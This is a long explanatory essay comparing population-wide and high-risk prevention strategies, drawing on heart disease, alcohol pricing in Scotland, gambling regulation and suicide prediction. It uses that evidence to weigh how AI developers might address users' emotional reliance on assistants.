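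High blood pressure can arise in both ways. A few people have it because a tumour of the adrenal gland releases hormones that raise it, and a population-wide measure such as putting less salt in bread does not remove that cause. In the 1950s the physician Robert Platt argued that hypertension in general was a distinct inherited disease, while Pickering held that it was the upper end of a continuous range. Later evidence mostly favoured Pickering, which is partly why blood pressure suits Rose's argument so well.

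Colin's emotional reliance may be what Ines does after a bad day, only far more often, or it may come from something Ines doesn't have at all, such as an untreated depression. A chart of everyone's usage may not show which is true, because two overlapping groups can look like one lopsided group. A more informative test would be to change the default for a random half of users and compare the heaviest users in each half, as well as the averages.

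### The prevention paradox

In 1985 Rose listed the advantages and drawbacks of both the population-wide and high-risk strategies. A high-risk strategy fits the individual and gives both patient and doctor a reason to make the effort. Its side effects are easier to justify because the patient is in real danger. But screening is costly, and the strategy must continue indefinitely because it leaves the underlying causes in place. It also asks patients to live differently from the people around them. In *Mental disorder and the strategies of prevention*, Rose compared the high-risk strategy to famine relief that feeds the hungry without tackling the causes of famine. He added that most high-risk people stay well, so doctors treat many who would never have become ill.

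A population-wide strategy can remove the cause and make the healthier behaviour normal, but each person gains very little, even when the population benefits greatly. Rose called this the prevention paradox. In *Revisiting Rose*, Manuel, Lim and colleagues (2006) estimated that lowering every Canadian adult's cholesterol by 2% would prevent 5,160 deaths from coronary heart disease over ten years. That is 42 deaths per 100,000 people, so about 2,400 people would have to change their diet to prevent one of those deaths.

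When the benefit per person is this small, even a minor side effect can outweigh it. According to *Combating Disease Mongering*, Rose himself called this balance of benefit and risk "worrisome", but people who accepted his main argument seem to have lost sight of the warning. In 1981 he suggested that measures that remove something unnatural, such as tobacco smoke, can generally be presumed safe, whereas measures that add something, such as a drug for healthy people, need much stronger evidence. The "polypill", a single tablet containing six low-dose drugs, belongs in the second category. Its proponents wanted everyone over 55 to take it, and estimated that this could cut coronary heart disease by 80%.

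The distinction is useful but less clear-cut for assistants. If training has made a model profess love for its users, stopping this removes something the product introduced. A notice that interrupts every long conversation is an addition, and the developer should have evidence that it doesn't harm people it interrupts during something important. Ordinary warmth is harder to classify because assistants have no natural level of warmth to return to.

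### Better prediction and cheaper drugs

Rose was arguing against a rather crude way of choosing whom to treat. Doctors in the 1980s often relied on one measurement, such as cholesterol above 6.2 mmol/L. By 2006 they could estimate each person's overall risk from age, sex, smoking, blood pressure and cholesterol, and they had statins, which lowered cholesterol with fewer side effects than older drugs. Manuel and colleagues asked whether Rose's conclusion still held after these changes.

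Using survey data on 6,760 Canadians, they compared the 2% cut in everyone's cholesterol with two ways of giving people statins. Treating the 11.1% of adults above the old cholesterol cut-off would prevent 15,500 deaths over ten years if all of them took the drug. Under New Zealand's guidelines, which went by overall risk, doctors would treat 12.9% of adults and prevent 35,800 deaths. Better prediction more than doubled the benefit with about 16% more patients. Under those guidelines, about 44 people would need treatment to prevent one death, against 2,400 for the population-wide measure. Over half of Canadian adults were at such low risk that together they accounted for only 0.5% of expected deaths, so heart disease looked much more like the second arithmetical example above than the first.

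Capewell and Graham (2010), in *Will Cardiovascular Disease Prevention Widen Health Inequalities?*, summarise the reply. Manuel and colleagues had included people who already had heart disease, which enlarged the high-risk group's share of deaths. Their headline figure assumed that every patient took the tablets, although barely half keep taking preventive drugs for long. They also assumed a 2% fall in cholesterol, when some populations had achieved 10–18%. Changing the last two assumptions is enough to reverse the ranking. If deaths fall roughly in proportion to cholesterol, a 10% fall prevents about 26,000 deaths, while statins taken by half the eligible patients prevent about 18,000. Manuel and colleagues had declined to say which strategy was better and recommended using both.

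In *The impact of clinical and population strategies on coronary heart disease mortality*, Ahmadi and Lanphear (2022) combined 22 studies of falling coronary deaths and attributed 48% of the decline to changes in risk factors across the population and 42% to medical treatment. They present this as support for Rose. But the 48% includes any fall in smoking, cholesterol or blood pressure, whether or not a public health measure caused it, and all 22 studies used the same model. The split also varied widely. In England and Wales, risk factors accounted for 53% of the decline between 1981 and 2000 and 34% between 2000 and 2007, while the share due to treatment rose from 38% to 52%. The better strategy may change as treatments improve.

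Ahmadi and Lanphear cite research from Scotland in which about half of people with high blood pressure went undetected, almost half of those detected were not receiving treatment, and about half of those on treatment still had poorly controlled blood pressure. Treatment therefore controlled the condition in roughly one in eight. Providing treatment is easier for a developer, which can change the model for a flagged account overnight, while a doctor depends on the patient to take tablets. But the developer still has to find the account and know what will help, and the user can always move to another app.

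Researchers built cardiology's risk scores by following thousands of people for years and recording who had heart attacks. Nobody can yet build a comparable score for emotional reliance, because there is no agreed outcome to predict. So the improvements that strengthened the high-risk strategy for heart disease don't necessarily strengthen it for emotional reliance.

Even a good risk score may pick out the wrong people, because those in most danger aren't always those a treatment helps most. Inoue (2025), in *The High-benefit Approach*, proposes choosing people by expected benefit. He and his colleagues reanalysed a large trial of intensive blood pressure treatment, using machine learning to estimate how much each kind of patient benefited. Choosing patients by expected benefit reduced cardiovascular risk by an average of 9.4 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for choosing those with high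 blood pressure. This was one trial, and a developer would need its own randomised data to do the same. But encouragement to ring a friend might plausibly help a user whose late-night conversations began three weeks ago and not help Colin, who has been having them for a year.

### Who gains from a measure for everyone

Katherine Frohlich and Louise Potvin objected in 2008 that population-wide measures can widen inequality. People with money, education and time often gain more from a health campaign than people without, so the gap grows even as average health improves. *A conceptual framework for selecting appropriate populations for public health interventions* describes their proposal to give separate attention to "vulnerable populations", groups whose shared social circumstances put them "at higher risk of risks". A high-risk strategy, by contrast, selects individuals by a measurement such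 as blood pressure and does nothing about the poverty behind it. Frohlich and Potvin meant their proposal to supplement Rose's strategy, not replace it.

Lindsay McLaren and colleagues replied that the effect depends on the kind of measure. Capewell and Graham take up their distinction between "agentic" measures, which work only if individuals change their behaviour, and "structural" ones, which change people's surroundings. In a German prevention study built on advice from professionals and the media, high cholesterol became less common only in the upper social groups. By contrast, social differences in blood folate shrank by 67% after American manufacturers began adding folic acid to cereals. Hospital admissions for heart attacks fell equally across social groups after Scotland banned smoking in enclosed public places. Capewell and Graham conclude that screening is more likely than structural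 measures to widen inequality, because a person has to attend, accept treatment and keep it up, and disadvantaged people are more likely to drop out at every stage.

A reminder to take a break is agentic even though everyone sees it, because it works only if the user acts on it. That is easier for Ines, who can close the app and ring her sister, than for Colin, who would have to get back in touch with friends he has been ignoring for months. A change in what the model says about itself is structural, because it works without any effort from the user. Unlike adding folic acid to cereal, though, it could hurt isolated users most, because they may depend on the model for company.

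### Small burdens on many people

In *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine*, the philosopher Stephen John describes meeting an epidemiologist who had just given a talk in praise of Rose. The man was furious that a friend had been fined for driving slightly over the speed limit, and wanted to know why the police didn't go after reckless young drivers, even though his own talk had answered that question. John thinks the reaction reflects more than poor arithmetic, because we have moral reasons both to help the people in the greatest danger and to prevent as much harm as possible, and sometimes we can't do both.

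John's *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"* (2014) examines ex-ante contractualism. Contractualists ask whether anyone affected by a policy could reasonably reject it. The ex-ante version judges each person's objection by their prospects before anyone knows who will come to harm. If the policy were to make an assistant less warm, Ines would object to losing some warmth in return for a slightly lower chance of becoming reliant. Colin would object to leaving the model alone. His objection is much stronger, so the theory favours the change even though there are many more people like Ines.

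The theory has more trouble when risk is spread evenly. If a million users each face a one-in-a-thousand chance of serious reliance, about a thousand will come to harm, but beforehand each has only a tiny complaint. Someone who cares about total harm will find that hard to accept. John concludes that the theory fits our intuitions in many such cases but may be impossible to reconcile with all of them.

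A defender of the population-wide strategy can point out that, over time, the people who bear its burdens are often the people who benefit. Ines might go through a divorce too, and a safer default would then protect her without anyone having to notice that she needed it. Losing some warmth until then would be something like paying for insurance. But people may reasonably decline insurance that costs more than it is worth to them, so the argument works only if the change takes little away from ordinary users.

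### Combining the strategies

Rose wanted both strategies. *The projected impact of population and high-risk strategies for risk-factor control* (Vartiainen, Laatikainen and colleagues, 2011) uses health surveys from rural Australia to simulate how each strategy, and the two combined, would affect five-year cardiovascular risk. Among men, lowering everyone's cholesterol by 10% and blood pressure by 5% would prevent 19.3% of heart attacks, strokes and similar events. Treating only men with high readings would prevent 12.6%, and doing both would prevent 24.1%.

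The combined figure is less than the sum because the first measure leaves fewer people for the second to treat. After the population-wide change, the share of men with high cholesterol dropped from 15% to about 4%. The high-risk strategy then takes less work, because a clinic, or a company's safety team, has fewer people to look after. But a test's positive predictive value falls as the condition becomes rarer, so a threshold that was acceptable before the change may be too loose after it.

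Proportionate universalism is another way of combining the two. The term comes from a 2010 review of health inequalities in England led by the epidemiologist Michael Marmot. The review recommended measures for everyone, increasing in scale and intensity with disadvantage. For example, every family with a new baby gets some health visits, and families in greater difficulty get more. Unlike Rose's two strategies, which divide people at a cut-off, Marmot's approach adjusts support across the whole range of disadvantage, including for people who are only moderately badly off.

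Marmot had social disadvantage in mind, so applying the idea to individual accounts is an adaptation. An assistant might encourage everyone's friendships when they come up, do so more often as someone spends more of their evenings talking to it, and offer substantial help to someone in Colin's position. Mistakes would do less harm than under a yes-or-no flag, because if the system scored Ines slightly too high, she would get only a little more of what everyone gets. The developer would still need a measure that ranks users roughly correctly, and hours of use alone would not do that.

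## Alcohol and gambling: whether heavy users change when everyone does

A measure that aims to cut everyone's emotional use of an assistant by a tenth helps Colin only if he responds to it as readily as Ines does. Researchers have argued since the 1950s about whether heavy drinkers change when everyone does. Alcohol and gambling are useful comparisons because governments and companies have tried both measures for everyone and measures for heavy users only, and because a minority of customers accounts for much of the consumption. Holmes, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *Public health impacts of increasing the minimum unit price for alcohol*, used survey data to model drinking in Scotland. About 4% of drinkers drank at harmful levels, meaning more than 50 units a week for men or 35 for women. (A British unit is 8 grams of pure alcohol, roughly half a pint of weak beer.) These people averaged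 64 units a week and drank about a fifth of all the alcohol.

### Why drinkers might move together

In the 1950s the French researcher Sully Ledermann noticed that deaths from liver cirrhosis rose and fell with a population's average alcohol consumption. This puzzled him, according to *The theory of collectivity of drinking cultures* (Raninen, 2020), because ordinary drinkers did not die of cirrhosis and most experts thought alcoholics were a different kind of drinker. He proposed that alcohol consumption has the same distribution in every population, so if the average rises, the number of very heavy drinkers must rise too.

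In 1985, the Norwegian researcher Ole-Jørgen Skog suggested why heavy drinkers might change their drinking when everyone else does. People mostly drink with others and adjust to their company. If a man's two closest friends stop ordering a third round, he will probably drink less too, and so may the people he drinks with on other nights. Each drinker directly influences only a few others, but chains of friends connect nearly everybody. Skog therefore expected a population, including its heavy drinkers, to "move in concert up and down the consumption scale".

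He thought people judge a change in their drinking relative to what they already drink. In his example, someone who drinks 20 litres a year would feel an extra five litres about as much as someone who drinks four would feel one extra litre. But he expected heavy drinkers to change by a somewhat smaller percentage than light and moderate drinkers when the average rose.

Skog's mechanism doesn't fit Colin well, because he talks to the assistant alone and has no companions whose habits he might adjust to. A new default would still reach him, but directly, because he uses the same model as everyone else. Evidence about how heavy drinkers respond when something changes for everyone at once is therefore more relevant to him than evidence that drinkers influence one another.

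Over long periods, light and heavy drinkers seem to change their consumption together. In *The collectivity of changes in alcohol consumption revisited* (2014), Rossow, Mäkelä and Kerr examined periods of 30 to 40 years in Finland and Norway, where average consumption was rising, and the United States, where it was falling. In all three countries, consumption in every group, from the lightest drinkers to the heaviest, changed in the same direction as the average and by roughly the same proportion.

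Other results are less clear-cut, partly because researchers disagree about what counts as moving together. *The decline in youth drinking in England* (Oldham, Callinan and colleagues, 2019) defines "hard collectivity" as everyone changing by the same proportion, "soft collectivity" as some groups changing less than others or not at all, and polarisation as some groups drinking more while others drink less. Its data, from surveys of English pupils aged 11 to 15, showed soft collectivity. With the same large share of non-drinkers excluded each year, average consumption fell by about two thirds between 2001 and 2016, from 8.2 to 2.8 units a week. At the 95th percentile it fell by 44%, from 28.6 to 16.1 units. A forecast based on the average would therefore have overstated how much the heaviest young drinkers cut down.

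Raninen notes that critics have long complained that Skog's theory is too vague to yield precise predictions, so researchers have read similar results as evidence both for and against it. No one has properly tested the theory's social mechanism, which would require data on who drinks with whom over many years.

### When heavy drinkers went the other way

Heavy drinkers and other drinkers changed in opposite directions early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Rossow, Bye and colleagues (2021), in *Changes in Alcohol Consumption during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, analysed two surveys of Norwegian drinkers, with 15,267 and 1,195 people. Average consumption barely changed overall. It fell slightly on average among the great majority of drinkers, many of whom reported no change, but rose substantially among the 5–10% who had been drinking the most. The size of that increase is uncertain because people reported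 only that they were drinking "slightly more" or "much more", and the researchers had to assume what that meant in units. They tried several assumptions, and the heaviest drinkers drank more under all of them.

*Changes in Alcohol Consumption during the COVID-19 Pandemic Are Dependent on Initial Consumption Level* reports a similar pattern across eight European countries. *Changes in self-reported alcohol consumption at high and low consumption* (Tran, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compares Lithuanian surveys from 2015 and 2020. Average consumption among drinkers fell by 7%, but the top tenth's rose by 34%. Even the second-highest tenth drank less. The reported amounts look too high to take literally, since they imply that the average Lithuanian drinker had about six drinks a day. Other things may also have changed over those five years.

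Rossow and colleagues suggest that drinkers change their drinking in the same direction when they all respond to the same thing, such as a new tax. The pandemic affected drinkers in different ways. Someone who drank mainly at parties lost the occasion to drink, while someone who drank to cope with stress had more stress. Making an assistant less warm might also affect users unevenly. Ines could take her complaints about work to her sister, but Colin might spend even longer trying to make the assistant warm again.

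In an older example, Sweden rationed alcohol between 1919 and 1955, particularly to control problem drinking. When the government abolished rationing, heavy drinking increased dramatically although total consumption changed little, which suggests that the limits had restrained problem drinkers. This is some of the better evidence that targeting heavy users can work. Few people would now accept a government tracking each person's alcohol purchases, but an AI company already has the equivalent records for every account.

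### How much harm falls on lighter drinkers

*Alcohol Consumption and the Preventive Paradox* (Kreitman, 1986) applied Rose's argument to alcohol. People who drank more than the recommended safe limits were at high risk, but they were only a minority of the people harmed. Kreitman calculated that if everyone kept within the limits, the benefit would be about the same as if the whole population cut its drinking to 70% of the current level. This result is usually used to argue for the population-wide strategy, but few governments could persuade a whole country to drink 30% less.

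Stockwell, Hawks and colleagues (1996), in *Unravelling the preventive paradox for acute alcohol problems*, objected that Kreitman had sorted people by their average consumption. Someone who drinks ten pints on Saturday and nothing the rest of the week has a moderate average, but if he falls down the stairs that night, moderate drinking was not the cause. When Stockwell and colleagues counted what people had drunk on the day they came to harm, or on their heaviest recent day, the paradox disappeared. *Re: Gmel et al (2000)*, a reply to a Swiss study, makes the same point. Most of the social problems occurred among people who at least occasionally drank 50 grams or more of alcohol (about six units) in one sitting.

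A developer that ranks accounts by monthly hours could make Kreitman's mistake. A woman who rarely uses the assistant might talk to it for nine hours on the night her mother dies and still have an ordinary monthly total. A response triggered by the conversation could reach her that night, but a flag for heavy users would not. However, emotional reliance usually takes longer than a night to develop, which makes it more like liver disease than an injury from a drunken fall, so the objection about occasions probably matters less for it.

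Critics also doubted the paradox because much of the evidence was self-reported harm, which might be mostly minor. *Alcohol and the preventive paradox* (Poikolainen, Paljarvi and Mäkelä, 2007) tested this by linking Finnish surveys to hospital and death registers. Among men, the 90% who drank less accounted for 70% of self-reported problems, 70% of alcohol-related hospital admissions and 64% of alcohol-related deaths, so the paradox was only slightly weaker for the most serious outcome. Among women, the 90% who drank less accounted for 93% of alcohol-related deaths, though that figure may be based on a small number of deaths.

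By these figures, a man in the top tenth was about five times as likely to die from alcohol as a man in the rest of the population. The top tenth would account for most of the deaths only if that ratio were more than nine. The true ratio may be higher than five, because some of the surveys dated from 1969 and the researchers counted deaths up to 2002. A man who drank lightly when surveyed at 25 but heavily at 45 would still count as a light drinker.

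### Scotland's minimum unit price

Scotland has had a minimum price per unit for alcohol sold to the public since 1 May 2018. It was 50p until September 2024, when the government raised it to 65p to make up for inflation. According to Public Health Scotland's *Evaluating the impact of minimum unit pricing for alcohol in Scotland* (2023), shops sold just under half of their alcohol for less than 50p a unit before the law. Pubs and restaurants already charged £1.08 a unit on average, so the law hardly affected them.

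The minimum price applies to everyone but affects heavy drinkers most, because they buy the cheapest alcohol. With the 50p minimum in place, Holmes and colleagues estimated that harmful drinkers bought 58% of their units for under 60p, compared with 28% for moderate drinkers. A developer could write a similar rule for an assistant, for example by training it to become more matter-of-fact in the third hour of a personal conversation. The rule would cover every account without requiring a list of people at risk, but Ines would never encounter it because she talks for only twenty minutes.

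Wyper, Mackay and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the impact of alcohol minimum unit pricing on deaths and hospitalisations*, estimated how Scotland's minimum price affected health. They modelled the trend and seasonal pattern in monthly rates of deaths and hospital admissions caused entirely by alcohol, from January 2012 until the law began. They used rates from England, which had no minimum price, to account for anything that affected both countries. They then estimated how far Scotland's rates in the 32 months after the law took effect differed from the rates expected without it.

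| Outcome | Estimated change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All deaths caused entirely by alcohol | −13.4% | −18.4% to −8.3% |
| Deaths from long-term conditions, such as liver disease | −14.9% | −20.8% to −8.5% |
| Deaths from acute causes, such as poisoning | +6.6% | −13.7% to +31.8% |
| All hospital admissions caused entirely by alcohol | −4.1% | −8.3% to +0.3% |
| Hospital admissions for acute causes | +9.9% | −1.1% to +22.0% |

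The fall in deaths is about 156 a year. Other methods put the fall between 11.6% and 13.8%, and leaving out the pandemic made little difference. When the researchers reran the analysis as if the law had started six months early, the apparent effect almost vanished, as it should if the law was the cause. Deaths fell most clearly in the poorest 40% of areas. Public Health Scotland also looked for other explanations, including changes in incomes, the number of shops selling alcohol and treatment services. It found none convincing, although it could not completely rule out changes in treatment.

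The actual number of deaths did not fall over the following years. National Records of Scotland's *Alcohol specific deaths remain high* gives 1,277 for 2023, the highest since 2008, and its *Alcohol-specific deaths fall 3%* (2026) gives 1,152 for 2025. The Institute of Alcohol Studies' *Alcohol-specific deaths rise in England in 2025* (2026) puts deaths in England in 2025 at 29% above their 2019 level. The law could have saved lives even as deaths rose, because they might have risen further without it. An AI company could misjudge a new default in the same way if it only compared the number of reliant users before and after, which is another reason to randomise the change.

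Alcohol sales fell by only 3%, which seems too little to reduce deaths by 13%. The likely explanation is that heavy drinkers, as a group, cut down more than everyone else. Wyper and colleagues cite studies in which the households that had bought the most alcohol cut back the most, while those that had bought little hardly changed. If harmful drinkers drank a fifth of the alcohol and accounted for the whole fall in sales, they would have cut down by roughly 14%. The risk of disease also rises steeply with heavy drinking, so a given reduction helps a heavy drinker much more than a moderate one.

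### Why deaths could fall if dependent drinkers did not change

The results for people with alcohol dependence were much less encouraging. For *The impact of Scotland's minimum unit pricing for alcohol policy*, Buykx, Perkins and colleagues (2024) interviewed 706 people in treatment in Scotland and northern England, one group before the law took effect and two afterwards. They asked each person about the week before entering treatment.

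The law changed what these people paid for alcohol. Before it, 61% of the Scottish participants paid less than 50p a unit on average, and a few months later only 6% did. But their drinking fell from about 188 units a week to 168 and then rose to 192, and drinking in the English group changed in much the same way. The researchers found no significant effect on drinking, severity of dependence or health, and no significant increase in drug use or financial hardship. However, the BBC's *Minimum unit price not changing alcoholics' habits* describes an earlier Public Health Scotland report in which some people had cut back on food and energy.

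Holmes, who also worked on the treatment study, thinks even the heaviest drinkers probably did cut down. Wyper and colleagues estimated that deaths from alcohol dependence syndrome fell by 23% and deaths from alcoholic liver disease by 12%. These conditions take years to develop, so Holmes and colleagues argue that deaths could only have fallen so quickly if people who were already ill drank less.

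The two findings conflict less than they first appear to. Buykx and colleagues planned for 200 Scottish participants in each group, enough to detect a 20% fall in drinking, but recruited 170, 190 and 123. They could therefore have missed a fall of 10%, which might still save lives among people with damaged livers. They also recruited people seeking help and asked about the week before that help began, which for many was probably one of their worst. Anyone who had cut down enough to manage without treatment would not have been in the sample, and many people who die of liver disease may never have used treatment services.

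If the treatment results are right, the minimum price mainly helped people who drank very heavily but could still drink less when the price rose. Public Health Scotland concluded that people with dependence need treatment and support that addresses its causes, in addition to any pricing policy. The equivalent for assistants would be a new default that stops many people from becoming as reliant as Colin but does little for Colin. A fall in the total number of reliant users would not be a reason for the developer to stop looking for people like him.

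The possible rise in acute harm also matters, though the estimates are too uncertain to establish it. Wyper and colleagues suggest that some people got drunk faster because they ate less to afford alcohol or switched from cider to spirits. Cheap cider and spirits had both become more expensive, but cider's price had risen more. Making an assistant less warm could likewise push some of its heaviest users towards a companion app.

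Raising the minimum price should reach more people. Holmes and colleagues predict that going from 50p to 65p would reduce the number of harmful drinkers by 29% and prevent 3,385 deaths over 20 years. Their model may be somewhat optimistic, because it implies that the original 50p minimum reduced consumption by about 5%, while evaluations found that sales fell by 3–3.5%. A higher minimum also affects moderate drinkers more, so it is less well targeted at harmful drinkers.

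### Norway's slot machines

Norway banned slot machines from accepting banknotes in 2006, then removed the machines from public places in 2007. Over the next two years it introduced a smaller number of less harmful ones. The banknote ban alone cut the money going through the machines by 40%, according to *A Critical Review of the Harm-Minimisation Tools Available for Electronic Gambling*.

Heavy gamblers responded to a ban on banknotes in gambling machines at least as much as light ones did. *Gambling consumption and harm*, a systematic review, describes a study by Hansen and Rossow in which young people gambled less often after the ban, whether they had been gambling a little or a lot. *Responsible product design to mitigate excessive gambling* adds that the share who gambled at least 80 times a year fell about three times as much as the share who gambled at least 20 times. One reason may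 be that problem gamblers are more likely to use large banknotes, so having to use coins would have affected them more.

*Addressing gambling harms by reducing the supply of electronic gambling machines* reports that Norway's removal of slot machines in 2007 reduced both gambling and demand for treatment. That study, which compares Italy and Finland, also cites research that in many places people did not simply move online when gambling venues became scarcer. But *Regulatory Measures' Effect on Gambling Participation*, an analysis of Norwegian survey data, found that slot machine play later increased again. Gambling also became less common in Sweden and Denmark over a similar period, so some of Norway's decline might have happened anyway. The Norwegian decline was steepest between 2005 and 2007, which suggests that the new rules caused a good part of it.

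South Australia had much less success when it reduced the number of machines in each venue. Gambling revenue went up, and although most gamblers had noticed the change, few said they were gambling less. If a venue still has an unoccupied machine whenever someone wants to play, removing a few others makes no difference to that person. A developer likewise needs to know which features its most reliant users depend on. If a user comes back because the assistant remembers his divorce, stopping it from using pet names may not affect him.

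### Whether low-risk gamblers carry most of the harm

Gambling researchers have also disagreed about the prevention paradox. In Australia, Matthew Browne and colleagues have argued that most gambling harm falls on people at low or moderate risk, because there are so many of them. Surveys elsewhere show something similar. In *National burden of gambling in Japan*, gamblers rated no-risk or low-risk on a screening questionnaire made up over 60% of the people reporting harm.

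Paul Delfabbro and Daniel King questioned what these surveys counted as harm. As *The Evolution of Gambling-Related Harm Measurement* explains, they wanted "some meaningful threshold" before a researcher called something a harm, such as evidence that it reduced a person's quality of life. The most common harms in the Japanese survey included having less spending money and smaller savings. Buying a lottery ticket leaves a person with less money to spend, but so does going to the cinema. If a survey counts that as harm, ordinary gamblers will inevitably account for most of the harm it records.

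Browne's side can reply that small losses still count as harm, particularly for people with little to spare. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* takes this view, arguing that the harms to low- and moderate-risk gamblers are milder individually but greater in total. It also cites a study in which people with two or three symptoms of gambling disorder, too few for a diagnosis, had more psychological and social difficulties than healthy people. This suggests that some of the harm below the diagnostic threshold is real.

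*Is there a health inequality in gambling related harms?*, another systematic review, supports part of each argument. Most of the reported harms occurred in lower-risk groups, but the most severe ones, such as serious psychological distress, were most common among problem gamblers. According to the review, if one person reports shame, distress and homelessness, a simple count treats them as three harms of equal weight.

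The weight given to each kind of harm can easily determine which group bears most of it. Suppose that 60% of the people harmed are low-risk gamblers. They bear most of the harm only if the others are, on average, harmed less than one and a half times as badly. The others include people who have lost their homes, so the true ratio could be far higher. A survey of assistant users has the same problem if it counts "I spent less time with friends this month" as harm. It would put Ines, if she once stayed in to chat instead of going to dinner, in the same category as Colin. A developer should decide how bad each outcome is before working out who bears most of the harm.

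### How gambling companies look for people at risk

Online gambling companies record every bet, much like an AI developer that has a record of every conversation. They typically look for signs such as rising deposits, long sessions, gambling late at night, larger bets after a loss and cancelled withdrawals. Software combines these into a risk score. Depending on the score, the company may send an automated message, phone the customer, limit their deposits or close the account.

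It is hard to establish how accurate these scores are. A company can't see a customer's debts or the bets they place elsewhere. Companies also need known cases to train the software on, and they often use customers who asked to be barred from gambling, because those requests are on record. But many people with a gambling problem never ask. An AI developer that trained a classifier on users who deleted their accounts and complained of dependence would have the same difficulty, because its known cases wouldn't include users like Colin, who has done neither.

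*A Critical Review of the Harm-Minimisation Tools Available for Electronic Gambling* describes a test of a system that rated players' risk as green, yellow or red and gave them feedback on their gambling. After 24 weeks, green and yellow players had cut their betting compared with a control group. Red players had also cut theirs, but no more than the controls. Nobody knew how well the colours matched standard measures of problem gambling, so some red players may have been wealthy people who enjoyed large bets. But if the ratings were broadly right, the system identified the players at highest risk and its feedback did not help them.

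More personal contact may work better. In a randomised trial led by Jakob Jonsson, Norway's state-owned gambling company contacted some of its highest-spending customers and told them how much they had lost. Those who got a phone call reduced their gambling more than those who got a letter, and both groups reduced it more than customers the company didn't contact. The company selected customers by spending alone. That may be good enough for a friendly phone call, which takes only a few minutes of a wrongly selected customer's time, but it would be a poor basis for closing accounts.

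Regulators have found that companies with detection systems do not always act in time. In 2023 the British Gambling Commission announced penalties of £19.2 million against companies in the William Hill group. It found that, among other failures, they had let a new customer spend £23,000 in 20 minutes without any checks.

### The conflict of interest over heavy users

Gambling companies have a financial incentive to set a high threshold for acting on signs of problem gambling. In 2020 a House of Lords committee reported that 60% of the industry's profits came from the 5% of customers who were problem gamblers or at risk of becoming so. A company loses one of its best customers when it stops such a person gambling, and it keeps the money from those it misses unless a regulator finds out. It can defend a high threshold as a way to avoid bothering people who don't have a problem. The betting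 records used to identify problem gamblers can also show which customers are worth a free bet or a personal account manager.

A population-wide rule reduces this conflict because competitors have to follow it too. Under Scotland's minimum price, retailers sold less alcohol but generally made up for it by charging more per unit, and they did not have to choose which customers to turn away.

The conflict is different for AI subscriptions because a subscriber usually pays a fixed monthly fee, while each reply costs the company computing power. Someone who talks for four hours a night brings in no more money than someone who talks for ten minutes, and costs more to serve. In January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was losing money on its $200-a-month subscriptions because people used them more than expected. A company in that position would save money if its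 heaviest users cut back, whereas a casino would lose money.

That doesn't remove the conflict entirely. A user who feels attached to an assistant is less likely to cancel, and may pay for a more expensive plan to get longer conversations. If the service carries ads, each extra hour of use can bring in more revenue. A company seeking investors may care more about growth in use than about this month's costs. A companion app that charges for extra messages or virtual gifts has nearly the same incentives as a gambling company.

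Even where heavy use loses money, what a user costs to serve is a poor guide to whether they need help. A programmer who runs several AI agents all day can use far more computing power than Colin does by typing for four hours, so a cap meant to save money could cut off the programmer and still let Colin talk until two in the morning.

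## Predicting suicide: what false positives cost when a problem is rare

Gambling companies find it hard to check their risk scores because they don't know which customers really have a problem. Suicide researchers can check theirs more easily because hospitals record treatment for self-harm and death certificates give causes of death. They can calculate scores from old records and count how many of the flagged people came to harm. The scores are wrong about most of the people they flag, largely because suicide is so rare. Emotional reliance appears to be rare enough to cause a milder version of the same problem.

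### How well models predict suicide

For decades clinicians relied on questionnaires and lists of risk factors. In 2017 Joseph Franklin and colleagues pooled 50 years of studies of these factors and found that they predicted suicidal thoughts and behaviour only slightly better than chance. *Demographics as predictors of suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2017), a companion analysis by the same team, covered 159 studies with an average follow-up of 9.4 years. Knowing that a characteristic raises someone's risk over a decade does little to help a doctor judge whether that person is in danger this month.

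Newer models combine many details from health records. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher et al., 2019) reviewed 64 of them, covering more than 14 million people. Most scored at least 0.80 for overall accuracy, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But in most of them, no more than 1% of the people flagged later died by suicide.

*Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* reports that the 5% of mental health visits with the highest scores accounted for 48% of subsequent suicide deaths. The score was therefore very informative, but only 0.26% of the patients in that top 5%, or about one in 385, died by suicide within 90 days.

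Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, pooled 53 more recent studies. In the studies that followed patients over time, the models flagged 45% of those who died by suicide and 5% of those who did not. They also calculated how a model as accurate as the better ones would perform in different populations. About one person in 10,000 dies by suicide each year, so if the model screened everyone, 0.1% of its flags would be correct. Among people who have just left hospital after self-harm, 2% die by suicide within a year, and 17% of flags would be correct. If the model instead predicted whether those patients would harm themselves again, which 16% do, 66% of flags would be correct.

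Some studies overstated their models' performance by testing them on samples with an artificially high share of cases, often half. For self-harm, the pooled sensitivity was 82% in studies that selected cases and controls, but 46% in studies that followed patients. An AI developer that tests a classifier on equal numbers of worrying and ordinary conversations would probably overstate its performance too.

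More elaborate models have not helped much. In *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors*, the best combination of models identified 18% of suicide attempts when it flagged the top 1% of visits by predicted risk, and 11% of its flags were correct. For a simpler model, the figures were 16% and 10%. An assistant's developer has what people write about their lives from day to day, which these researchers lacked, but nobody knows how much that would improve predictions.

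Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, are more optimistic. They reviewed 167 models and identified five that performed well on new data. However, researchers had tested only 14 on new data, and every study that developed a model had a high risk of bias. Seyedsalehi and colleagues also describe the practical argument for prediction, which is that a clinic with too few places has to choose whom to see first, and without a model its staff will rely on their own judgement. A fair test would compare the model with that judgement, which is also fallible.

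### The US veterans' programme

The US Veterans Health Administration has used such a model nationwide since 2017, in its REACH VET programme. Each month the model scores patients using their health records, and every facility receives the names of those in its top 0.1%. Patients in the top 0.1% under an earlier version of the model died by suicide at 30 times the rate of patients overall. Clinicians review each flagged patient's care, try to contact them and offer help such as a safety plan, which sets out what the person can do in a crisis.

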